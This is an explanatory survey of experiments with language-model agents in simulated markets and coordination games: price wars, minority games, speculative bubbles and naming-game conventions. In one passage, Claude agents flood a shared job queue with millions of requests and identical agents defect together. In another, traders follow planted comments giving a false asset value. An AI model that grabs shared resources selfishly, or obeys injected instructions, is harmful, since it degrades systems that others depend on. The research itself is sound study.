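Karten, Crow and Jin, whose used-car market tested buyers against false identities, tested sellers in a market called "The Crash". Five firms, all run by the same language model, sold one product for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with $500. Every day it chose a price and bought stock at $1 a unit, then paid $2 in overheads and a 5 per cent tax on its cash. A firm whose cash fell below zero left the market permanently. About 30 customers arrived each day, and each compared a few firms at random and bought from the cheapest. Each firm's prompt included the previous day's prices from some rivals and a record of its own last three days.

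The table shows the results for markets where customers compared three firms. Karten and colleagues ran the market three times with each model, so each percentage is based on 15 firms.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

In the Gemini markets, firms undercut one another until prices fell below the $1 they paid for stock. Most went bankrupt, and a survivor with no competition then raised its price. This is a one-off price war by the definitions above, because bankrupt firms cannot return to undercut the survivor and begin a second round.

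The first remedy was to change the prompt for some firms. Each of these "stabilizing firms" was instructed never to sell below cost, to hold its price when others cut theirs and to buy only the stock it expected to sell. It was also reminded of its most successful days. When customers looked at only one firm each, making three of the five firms stabilizing cut bankruptcies to between 13 and 20 per cent. When customers compared three firms, more than 80 per cent of Gemini and GPT 5.4 firms went bankrupt with three stabilizing firms. For GPT 5.4 that is worse than with none, though in a sample of 15 firms the difference could easily be chance. Making all five Gemini firms stabilizing reduced the figure to 7 per cent. When customers compared all five firms, at least 65 per cent went bankrupt with every model, even if all five were stabilizing.

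As a second remedy, Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewarding it for keeping the market healthy. In 32-day trials, the share of ordinary, untrained firms that survived alongside the trained ones rose from zero to 68 per cent. Prices settled near $2, twice the cost of the stock, which is good for the firms but not necessarily for their customers.

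### Is it the same short-sightedness?

Part of the Crash follows from the rules, whatever program sets the prices. Suppose the five firms charge different prices and each customer compares three firms at random. The cheapest firm makes 60 per cent of the sales, the second cheapest 30 per cent and the third 10 per cent. The two most expensive firms sell nothing, because any customer who sees one of them also sees a cheaper firm. A firm that neither buys nor sells spends its $500 on overheads and tax in about 51 days. If the same two firms stay the most expensive for that long, they disappear. Customers then compare all three remaining firms, so only the cheapest makes any sales, and it is soon the only firm left.

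This also explains why the stabilizing prompt failed when customers compared all five firms. Holding a price above cost does not help a firm with no customers. Kephart and Greenwald's formula predicts that the market becomes less stable when customers compare more prices, a result Karten and colleagues call counterintuitive. When every customer compares at least two prices, competition pushes the price down to cost. A firm that sells at cost cannot pay $2 a day in overheads, so even sellers that priced exactly as the theory recommends would go bankrupt.

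Selling below cost is harder to explain as a myopic best response. In the 1999 model, a myopic seller never does it, because charging the full value always earns something. In The Crash, however, firms pay for stock before they sell it. Once a firm has too much stock, selling a unit for 80 cents is better than not selling it, so a myopic but sensible seller might go below $1 to get rid of the excess. Karten and colleagues do not report how much of the below-cost selling happened for this reason.

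The untrained Qwen firms provide some evidence of bad management. At first, none of the ordinary firms survived 32 days, although a firm that started with $500 and did nothing would still have had about $65. These firms must have lost money through their own decisions, by buying too much stock or selling it too cheaply.

The differences between models also count against a purely mechanical explanation. Five copies of a myopic program would behave the same way whichever company wrote them, but Claude's firms all survived a year under rules that ruined most of Gemini's. They charged $1.94, well above the roughly $1.33 that five firms with equal sales would need to cover their costs. They may have matched one another's prices or taken turns being cheapest, and either would keep every firm in business at the customers' expense. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) notes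 that repeated play can support both low and near-monopoly prices.

Karten and colleagues did not run a simple experiment that could separate the effects of the market's rules from those of the model. It would put the old myopic program and the derivative follower into the same market, with the same overheads and tax. If those programs went bankrupt as often as Gemini did, the market's rules would be the cause. It would also help to assign a quarter of the customers to firms at random. A firm that raised its price would then keep some sales, and the single price war might become the cycle that Greenwald and Kephart described.

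## Crowding and bubbles: what happens when agents think alike

In some situations an agent does well only by acting differently from most of the others, like a driver looking for the road that other drivers avoid. Agents that think alike cause crowding in these situations because they make the same choice. In a rising stock market, an agent can do well for a while by acting like the others, because each new buyer pushes the price up and makes the earlier buyers look right. Agents that think alike can then cause a bubble, a rise in price far above what the asset is worth, often followed by a crash.

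### The El Farol bar

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe that used to offer Irish music on Thursdays. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagines 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

Any forecast that everyone shares defeats itself. Suppose all 100 people expect the same attendance as last week, which was 35. They all go, and the bar is packed. The next week they all expect 100 and stay home, and the week after that they all expect an empty bar and go, so the bar is always either packed or empty. A cleverer forecast doesn't help if everybody uses it. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) repeats Arthur's point that people who reason with the same tools, and never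 choose at random, all make the same wrong decision.

Arthur therefore gave his simulated customers different forecasting rules. He wrote several dozen and assigned each customer a random handful. Each customer follows whichever of its own rules has been the most accurate so far. If recent attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, a customer using the rule "same as last week" predicts 35 and goes to the bar, while one using "same as five weeks ago" predicts 76 and stays at home.

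Average attendance always converged to 60. Customers kept switching rules, but on average about 40 per cent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and the rest predicted fewer. If too many customers expected a crowd, few came, and the rules that had predicted a crowd lost credibility.

The right average is weak evidence that agents are intelligent, as it was with random traders in an auction. In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet shows that average attendance settles at the bar's comfortable level even when the agents are simple automata. An average of 60 can also include nights with 20 customers and nights with 100, so later researchers concentrated on the size of the swings.

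### The minority game

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the bar problem into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose side 0 or side 1, and those on the less popular side win. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated the game with 11 to 1,001 players.

Players know which side won each of the last *m* rounds. If *m* is 3, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. Each player receives two strategies at random and plays the one that would have won more often so far.

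The usual measure of the swings is volatility, which is based on the number of players on one side minus the number on the other. It is the variance of this difference over many rounds, divided by the total number of players. If every player chooses a side by tossing a coin, the volatility is 1. A lower figure means that the sides are closer to equal in size, so more players win.

Savit and colleagues found that volatility depends almost entirely on the ratio of possible histories to players, 2^*m*/*N*, and is lowest at an intermediate ratio of roughly 0.5. With 101 players, volatility was lowest when players remembered six rounds, a ratio of 64/101, or 0.63. A later review, *Econophysics* (2009), gives the critical value as 0.3374.

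When the ratio is small, there are few distinct strategies relative to the number of players, and crowds form in a regular pattern. The first time a given history occurs, the players split about evenly. Suppose side 1 wins. Every strategy that recommended side 1 gains a point. The next time the same history occurs, a player chooses side 1 if either of its two strategies recommends it. Only the quarter of players whose strategies both recommend side 0 choose it. The other three quarters crowd onto side 1 and lose. The strategies that recommended side 0 then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the cycle restarts.

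When the ratio is very large, the players' strategies have little in common and the group behaves almost like coin tossers. At intermediate ratios, the players differ enough to avoid all crowding into the same choice, but their choices are still linked because they all favour strategies that have done well against the rest of the group. They do better than coin tossers without being told to coordinate.

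In the crowded games, knowing the last *m* winning sides doesn't help a player predict the next one. This market is efficient in the financial sense, because its traders have already used all the information available to them, but it produces fewer winners than if they chose sides by tossing coins.

### Language models in the minority game

Copies of one language model bring the same habits to the game, rather than receiving random strategies. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports games in which 11 agents played 100 rounds, with the last three winning sides in their prompts. The analysis covers the second half of each run. Volatility was 1.00, the same as with coin tossers, when every agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and 2.59 when every agent ran on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The payoffs imply that about 3.3 Pro agents won per round, compared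 with 4.1 Flash-Lite agents and a maximum of 5. Three past results allow eight possible histories, and dividing eight by the 11 players gives a ratio of 0.73, which is near the range where Savit's programs coordinated well.

Chong and colleagues also mixed the two models. A win earned 1 point and a loss cost 1.

| Pro agents among the 11 | Pro's average payoff minus Flash-Lite's |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 |
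| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

Their explanation is that a good response to the crowd stops working once enough agents adopt it. From the runs, they estimated that after a given history a Flash-Lite agent picks the side its group favours 53.9 per cent of the time, and a Pro agent picks the opposite side 73.7 per cent of the time. On average, a Flash-Lite agent then adds 0.539 − 0.461 = 0.078 to the favoured side's lead, and a Pro agent subtracts 0.737 − 0.263 = 0.474, so one Pro agent cancels out about six Flash-Lite agents. Once more than about one agent in seven is Pro, the side that Pro agents tend to pick is, on average, the more crowded one.

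The measured advantage disappeared at a share of about 13 per cent, close to the predicted 14. But each result comes from one to three runs, and the prediction could plausibly lie anywhere from 7 to 25 per cent. It is also unclear whether Pro was responding to the other agents at all. If the six Pro agents had merely shared a habit that didn't depend on what the others did, they would have lost by almost as much, because six out of 11 are a majority whichever side they choose.

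The obvious remedy is randomness. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number each round, to use or ignore. With six Pro agents, volatility fell from 1.60 to 1.06, but this was a single run, and the Pro agents still did worse than the others. Few agents used the number to choose a side at random. The rule of choosing side A whenever the number was below one half matched only 58 per cent of Pro's choices and 52 per cent of Flash-Lite's.

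Chong and colleagues also summarise *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), in which groups of three or four agents shared a limited resource. Larger models overloaded it more often, but the prompts also differed between models, so size may not be the cause.

### One branch name and 2.4 million requests

Agents also make the same choices when nobody has set up a game for them to play. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes groups of Claude agents working together on software. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code. In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders realistic images, or a compiler that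 can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into the same failures even though they could talk to one another.

The choice of branch name is probably not an emergent pattern, because thirty copies of the model working alone might well have picked it just as often. Making the same choice causes harm when the copies have to share something.

In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

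Similarity is a less certain cause of this failure. Asking more often improves an agent's own chances whatever the others do, so a varied group of selfish agents might also have flooded the queue. But similarity removes the chance that some agents will hold back. Anthropic saw the same thing in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where identical agents all defected at once. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing, though whether it works would depend on the model and its instructions.

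Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did because they will have different backgrounds, and therefore different contexts, and will not all be Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would. That is plausible, but the experiments did not include groups of people for comparison.

Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its value, then measured how similar the remainders were. The remainders were more similar between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

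This matters because adding agents only averages out their independent errors. If each of *N* agents has a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the group's average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*.

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first stays the same. In the data from Ross and colleagues, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even adding an unlimited number of similar models would remove only about half the variance.

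### When agreement helps a market

Agreement among traders is useful if they agree on the right price. Ross and colleagues simulated a market where an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and traders could see a signal of this value. As the researchers replaced more of the random traders with language models, the price followed the true value more closely.

The result reversed when the traders shared bad information. In every round, the researchers added eight comments to each prompt, claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. In markets with only language-model traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Because the comments amounted to instructions, the experiment was partly a test of obedience. It also shows why a shared source is dangerous. Random traders'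 mistakes mostly cancel out, but the mistakes here all pushed the price in the same direction.

### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

Traders in a real market have no reliable signal of what a share is worth, and have to form expectations from prices that depend on everyone else's expectations. In the 1990s Arthur, John Holland, Blake LeBaron, Richard Palmer and Paul Tayler built the Santa Fe artificial stock market to study this problem. The market has one stock, which pays a varying dividend, and a safe asset that pays fixed interest.

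Each of the 25 traders has 100 forecasting rules, each with a condition and a formula. The condition might be that the price is high compared with the dividend, or above its recent average. The formula uses the current price and dividend to predict the sum of the next price and dividend. A trader uses the most accurate of its rules whose conditions currently hold. The forecast determines how many shares the trader demands, and the price adjusts until total demand equals the number of shares available.

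A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, periodically deletes a trader's least accurate rules and replaces them with altered copies or combinations of better ones. A rule therefore survives if it forecasts well in a market that other traders' rules have created. The same was true in the El Farol simulation, but here new rules keep appearing.

The outcome depended on how often traders revised their rules. When each trader did so about once every 1,000 periods, forecasts converged and the price stayed close to the value that standard theory predicts. When each did so about every 250 periods, the market had temporary bubbles and crashes, and traders kept using rules based on past price movements.

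A slow learner judges a rule on a long record, so a brief trend has little effect. A fast learner may adopt a rule such as "rising prices will keep rising" after a short run of successes. If enough traders adopt it, their buying pushes prices up further, which makes the rule look even better.

Norman Ehrentreich later found that a fault in the program's mutation step favoured rules with more conditions, which exaggerated the amount of trading on past prices. With the fault corrected, traders learned to ignore such conditions, but the price data still suggested two regimes, depending on how fast they learned. The effect of learning speed is therefore better supported than the original account of what the traders had learned.

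### Positive and negative feedback

A simpler experiment isolates the effect of expectations. Six participants forecast a price for 50 rounds, and the average of their forecasts largely determines the price. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a 2009 experiment of this kind with language models. The experiment has two versions, and both add a small random disturbance to the price.

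- Positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)
- Negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

With positive feedback, higher forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy because they expect it to rise. With negative feedback, higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more and create a glut. In both versions, the price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60.

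If everyone forecasts 70, the price is 69.5 with positive feedback and 50.5 with negative feedback. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and the reward falls with the square of the error until it reaches zero at an error of 7. The forecast of 70 therefore earns 1,294 points with positive feedback and nothing with negative feedback. Agents who agree on a wrong forecast lose out under negative feedback, as they do in the El Farol bar, but under positive feedback their agreement moves the price close to the forecast.

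People in the original experiment usually found the equilibrium within about ten rounds under negative feedback, but often kept overshooting it under positive feedback. GPT-4 behaved similarly under negative feedback, settling in 10 to 15 rounds, while GPT-3.5 needed about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long, slow swings.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how strongly each forecaster followed trends. With positive feedback, people added about two-thirds of the latest price change to their forecasts on average, and with negative feedback they added nothing. Both models made the same distinction, although the agents varied less than people did. The results also depended on the set-up. GPT-4 did not converge in either market when its prompt included only its most recent reply, but did when it included the last three.

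One of GPT-3.5's price rises seems to have ended by accident. After a long climb, one agent wrote that it expected the price to keep rising, but lowered its numerical forecast by 2.5. The price stopped rising, and within a few rounds the other agents were forecasting a fall. Randomness in a model's output can apparently reverse a market trend, and an agent's stated reasons don't always match its forecast.

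### Forecasting two rounds ahead

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a market much more prone to bubbles. It uses the price formula from the positive-feedback market without the random disturbance, but participants must forecast two rounds ahead.

That small change has a large effect on trend followers. Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 61, and everyone expects it to keep rising by the latest amount each round. If they forecast one round ahead, they predict 62. The price comes out at 61.9, then rises by less each round until it peaks at about 64. If they forecast two rounds ahead, they predict 63. The price comes out at 62.9, then 66.3, and passes 300 eight rounds after it was at 61.

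Each market had six agents and ran for 50 rounds. The prompt gave the average dividend, 3, and the interest rate, 5 per cent, but not the asset's value, which the agents had to work out for themselves (3/0.05 = 60). Forecasts were capped at 1,000, though agents learned of the cap only when they tried to exceed it. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. The peak prices below are calculated from the overpricing they report.

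| Six forecasters of the same kind | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 |
| People (2008 experiment) | 83% | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 |

The other six models formed no bubbles. There were only six runs for people and for several of the models, but most models did the same thing every time.

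A bubble can grow even when everyone forecasts the price perfectly. This happens if the gap between the price and 60 grows by exactly 5 per cent a round and everyone expects it to. In nearly all of Qwen3-14B's bubbles, the gap grew significantly faster than that, which suggests speculation. The same was true of most human bubbles, but of only about one in six of o3's.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need agents of middling ability, because a weak model does not extrapolate an accelerating trend and a strong one calculates 60 and sticks to it. They have some causal evidence for the claim about weak models. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, the step in which the model works through a problem before answering, its bubbles disappeared. The claim about strong models is less certain, because o3 was a strong model and formed a bubble in every run. They say that a model must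 also be willing to make aggressive forecasts, but that willingness is hard to judge before seeing how the model behaves.

### Markets where agents trade

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) let language models buy and sell shares. Each of 20 traders started with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 rounds, traders submitted orders and the software found the price that allowed the most trades. Cash earned 5 per cent a round, and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7. At a price of 14, a share earned the same average return as cash, since 5 per cent of 14 is 0.7. After the last round, every share turned into 14 units of cash.

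Henning and colleagues ran three markets with each of six models, all of which are now old, and 19 markets with people. In each model market, all 20 traders ran on the same model.

| Traders | Mean squared distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 |
| People (average price path) | 429.8 |

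The square root of the last figure is nearly 21, so people typically traded far above 14. GPT-3.5's prices were about 5 away from 14, and Claude's were less than 1 away. Grok-2 produced a modest bubble and crash, and GPT-3.5's prices climbed without crashing. Gemini traded well below 14 for a time, a mistake that Henning and colleagues did not see people make to that extent. When they put all six models into the same market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs, and the third had a visible bubble.

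In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2024) used a continuous double auction and gave agents different roles in their prompts, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker. One agent, told to speculate, divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5 per cent to get a value of $28. Since the price was $29, it offered to sell at $29.50.

Lopez-Lira found that agents kept to their assigned strategies even when they lost money, and that bubbles could form depending on the mix of roles. A bubble can emerge from the interactions of agents told to be momentum traders, just as a price war can emerge among programs written to undercut each other, but it is not evidence that a language model would speculate without being told to.

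Ouyang and Sui (2026) report in *Dissecting AI Trading* that language-model traders gave extra weight to recent price changes and reproduced classic findings from human bubble experiments. Changing the prompt could make the bubbles significantly larger or smaller.

### Why some markets stay calm

The calm markets of Henning and colleagues and the wild ones of Saxena and colleagues used different models, but they also differed in what the agents were told. Henning's prompt stated several times that a share's final value was 14, and it included a warning that anyone who paid more near the end might lose money. Saxena's agents had to calculate the value themselves, and in the runs with bubbles few of them mentioned it. But stating the value isn't enough to keep a market calm, because the people in Henning's experiment had matching instructions and still traded far above 14.

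The two markets also reward different things. In Henning's, a trader who thinks the price is too high can sell and make money if the price falls to 14. In Saxena's, agents earn points only for accurate forecasts. An agent that knows the asset is worth 60 gains nothing by forecasting 60 while the price is 500, so it has a reason to join the bubble.

Prior knowledge of the experiment also complicates the results. When Saxena and colleagues asked each model to identify the experiment from its instructions, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 did so. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its prompt, and this makes its steady forecasts of 60 less impressive. But prior knowledge does not explain the bubbles, because Qwen3-14B, whose bubbles were closest to the human ones, showed no sign of it.

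A model that keeps prices stable when trading only with its own copies may not do so in a market with other traders. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with six different models, two of which always formed bubbles on their own and four of which never did. Bubbles formed in about half the runs, sometimes after a long calm period. The price rose well above 650, which could not have happened if Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60.

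The researchers then put one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both started by forecasting 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously, earning 320 points a round on average, and the bubbles grew more slowly than when all six agents were Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast. It earned 536 points a round, more than the Qwen agents, and the bubbles in its markets rose and collapsed faster.

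## Conventions: how a population settles on one way of doing things

A convention is a regularity that each member of a group follows because it expects the others to, where another regularity would have served as well. Driving on the left is the usual example, since British drivers prefer the left only because other British drivers use it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard definition in *Convention* (1969): everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Studies of software agents usually drop that last condition and look only at behaviour.

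A convention such as driving on one side of the road needs no enforcement, because a driver who ignores it is likely to get hurt. Other norms depend on punishment. Someone who drops litter saves herself a walk to the bin, and may stop only if others punish her. An authority can also impose a rule from outside, as Emergence AI did when it gave its simulated towns a constitution with compulsory voting. To tell which of these sustains a behaviour, a researcher has to ask what would happen if the punishment or the authority disappeared.

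The arbitrariness of a convention is easier to observe. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where landowners and labourers share the crop. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. To test for the same arbitrariness in software, Anagnou and Salge propose running a simulation many times under similar conditions to see whether the population settles on different outcomes.

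### Two stable outcomes

Suppose two agents each pick a name, Q or M, without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.

| | Other picks Q | Other picks M |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks Q** | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
| **Agent picks M** | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, since an agent that switched names while the other did not would earn 150 points less. If an agent thinks the other will pick Q with probability *p*, then picking Q earns 150*p* − 50 on average and picking M earns 100 − 150*p*, so Q is better when *p* is above one half. But *p* depends on what the other agent expects, and the payoffs are the same for both names, so any argument for Q applies equally to M.

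Each agent could toss a coin, which is a third equilibrium and earns 25 points on average. This equilibrium is unstable, because as soon as one agent is slightly more likely to pick Q, the other does best by always picking Q. To settle on a name, the agents need something besides the payoffs. Lewis suggested an explicit agreement, a precedent, or a feature that makes one option stand out.

In *On the Emergence of Social Conventions* (1997), Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied how software agents could settle on a convention themselves. In their earlier work, a designer imposed a "social law" on the agents before they started. In the 1997 paper, agents meet in random pairs and follow a rule called highest cumulative reward. An agent switches actions when the other action has earned it more in total over the meetings it remembers. Suppose the actions are Q and M, and an agent gains 1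 point when it matches its partner and loses 1 when it doesn't. An agent that has played Q three times and matched once has a total of −1 from Q and 0 from M, so it switches to M. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that in a game like this, the population eventually reaches a convention and never leaves it.

### The naming game

In the naming game, agents have to agree on a name for an object, and they don't need a list of permitted names. Luc Steels introduced the game in the 1990s, and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues published the standard minimal version in 2006. Each agent keeps an inventory of names, which starts empty. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives the rules.

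1. The software picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker says a random name from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty.
3. If the listener already has that name, the meeting is a success, and both agents delete every other name.
4. If not, the meeting is a failure, and the listener adds the name to its inventory.

Four agents might agree on a name like this.

| Speaker and listener | Name | Result | A | B | C | D |
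|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | ba (invented) | failure | ba | ba | | |
| C to D | ko (invented) | failure | ba | ba | ko | ko |
| B to C | ba | failure | ba | ba | ko, ba | ko |
| C to A | ba | success | ba | ba | ba | ko |
| A to D | ba | failure | ba | ba | ba | ko, ba |
| D to B | ba | success | ba | ba | ba | ba |

Which word wins depends on chance choices like C's in the fourth meeting. C could just as easily have said "ko", and A would then have added it.

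In a large population, inventories fill up with competing names at first and then slowly become more alike, until one name suddenly takes over. The takeover speeds up as the name spreads, because agents say a common name more often, more listeners already have it, and each success deletes its rivals from both agents' inventories. The number of meetings needed for agreement grows roughly as the population to the power 1.5, so four times as many agents need about eight times as many meetings.

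### How many dissenters overturn a convention

Once everyone uses the same name, no agent gains by changing alone. A committed minority, which uses another name whatever happens, can still overturn the convention if it reaches a minimum size, called the critical mass.

A simple rule shows why a committed minority must reach a threshold size to change a convention. Suppose each ordinary agent in a large population uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. If 10 per cent of agents are committed to a new name, an ordinary agent seldom meets three of them in five, and only about 1 per cent of ordinary agents use the new name at any time. If 20 per cent are committed, about 6 per cent of ordinary agents use the new name at first. That raises its share of the whole population to about 25 per cent, which leads about 10 per cent of ordinary agents to use it, and the share keeps growing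 until everyone does. Under this rule the threshold is about 16.5 per cent.

The threshold depends on the rule, and theoretical models put it anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent. Damon Centola and colleagues measured it among people in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). In online groups of 20 to 30, they paid pairs of people for giving the same name to a picture of a face. After a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to push another. Groups switched when the confederates made up about 25 per cent of members, but not when they made up a smaller share. That figure is specific to the experiment's set-up, since estimates from society at large range from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic changes to 40 per cent for the share of women in corporate leadership.

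### Language models in the naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) had language models play a version of this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Each population had 24 copies of one model. The software paired agents at random, and both agents in a pair chose one of ten letters at the same time. The payoffs were the same 100 and −50 points as above. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, with both choices and the points, and described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" without mentioning a population.

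All four models reached consensus on a single letter. Three of them, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within 15 population rounds. If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, that is at most 360 meetings. Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds. In a later benchmark of twelve models, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that converged did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical program.

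The agents behaved much like Shoham and Tennenholtz's, though nobody gave them the rule. When choosing between two letters, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a successful first meeting and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a failed one.

#### A bias that appears after the first move

If Q and M are equally good, each should win about half the runs. The table shows how often an agent with no history chose M, how often M won, and how many committed agents it took to overturn an established consensus.

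| Model | First choices for M | Runs won by M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split, yet M won every run with two of the models. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The evidence for it is weak for Claude, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. Claude's consensus was also equally easy to overturn in either direction.

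The bias comes from how a model responds to a mixed history. After one failed meeting between a Q and an M, both Llama 3.1 agents usually switch, so they swap letters and neither letter becomes more common. After two failures, an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q next 45 per cent of the time, while an agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time. Without a bias, the two rates would be equal. Differences of this kind give M a lead, and later successes enlarge it.

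#### The minorities compared

The critical masses range from 2 per cent (one Llama 3 agent in 48) to 67 per cent (16 Llama 2 agents in 24, a majority). A Llama 3.1 population that started with consensus on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. Claude's critical mass, 21 per cent, is close to the figure for humans.

The models' figures are not strictly comparable. The Llama 3 populations were twice as large, their agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and each figure came from three runs instead of ten. For the other models, a minority counted as successful only if it won within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might have won eventually. But the later benchmark confirms that models differ from people in critical mass. It produced estimates for seven of its twelve models, and none fell in the human range, which it gives as 21 to 25 per cent.

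### Do the agents just prefer the same letter?

Copies of one model might agree only because they all favour the same option, as Anthropic's agents may have done with their branch names. This happened in one version of the experiment, where agents could use the whole alphabet. Individual Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move, and the population always settled on A. A much weaker preference would be enough, because in the classical game even a slight lean towards one of two names makes the whole population converge on it.

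Flint Ashery and colleagues used several controls against this. They shuffled the order of the letters in every prompt to rule out a preference for whichever came first. They measured the first choices of agents with no history. They also replaced the letters with random six-character strings, keeping only pairs between which the model was almost exactly indifferent, and populations still reached consensus. When Llama 3 agents chose between F and J, 24 of 40 runs settled on F and 16 on J, which a fixed shared preference could not produce.

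These controls show that agreement does not depend on a preference the agents bring to their first move. But the model's reaction to two failures is also a preference, and a researcher can find it by giving a single agent an invented history. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did this systematically in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history of up to five meetings, 1,365 in all, and then simulated populations from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched populations of live models. The collective bias therefore follows from the behaviour of individual agents, but a simple test of their first choice would not predict it.

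A population can even settle on a different option from the one its agents first choose individually. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same tendencies across the four models, yet populations of two models converged on "her" and those of the other two on "his".

#### Larger populations are more predictable

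A few lucky early matches can decide which word a small population settles on, but in a large population the luck averages out and the model's slight preference determines the result. Flint and colleagues plotted results for GPT-4o populations of different sizes choosing between "White" and "African". "African" won 63 per cent of runs in the smallest population and 72, 98 and 100 per cent in successively larger ones. The population size above which the same word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

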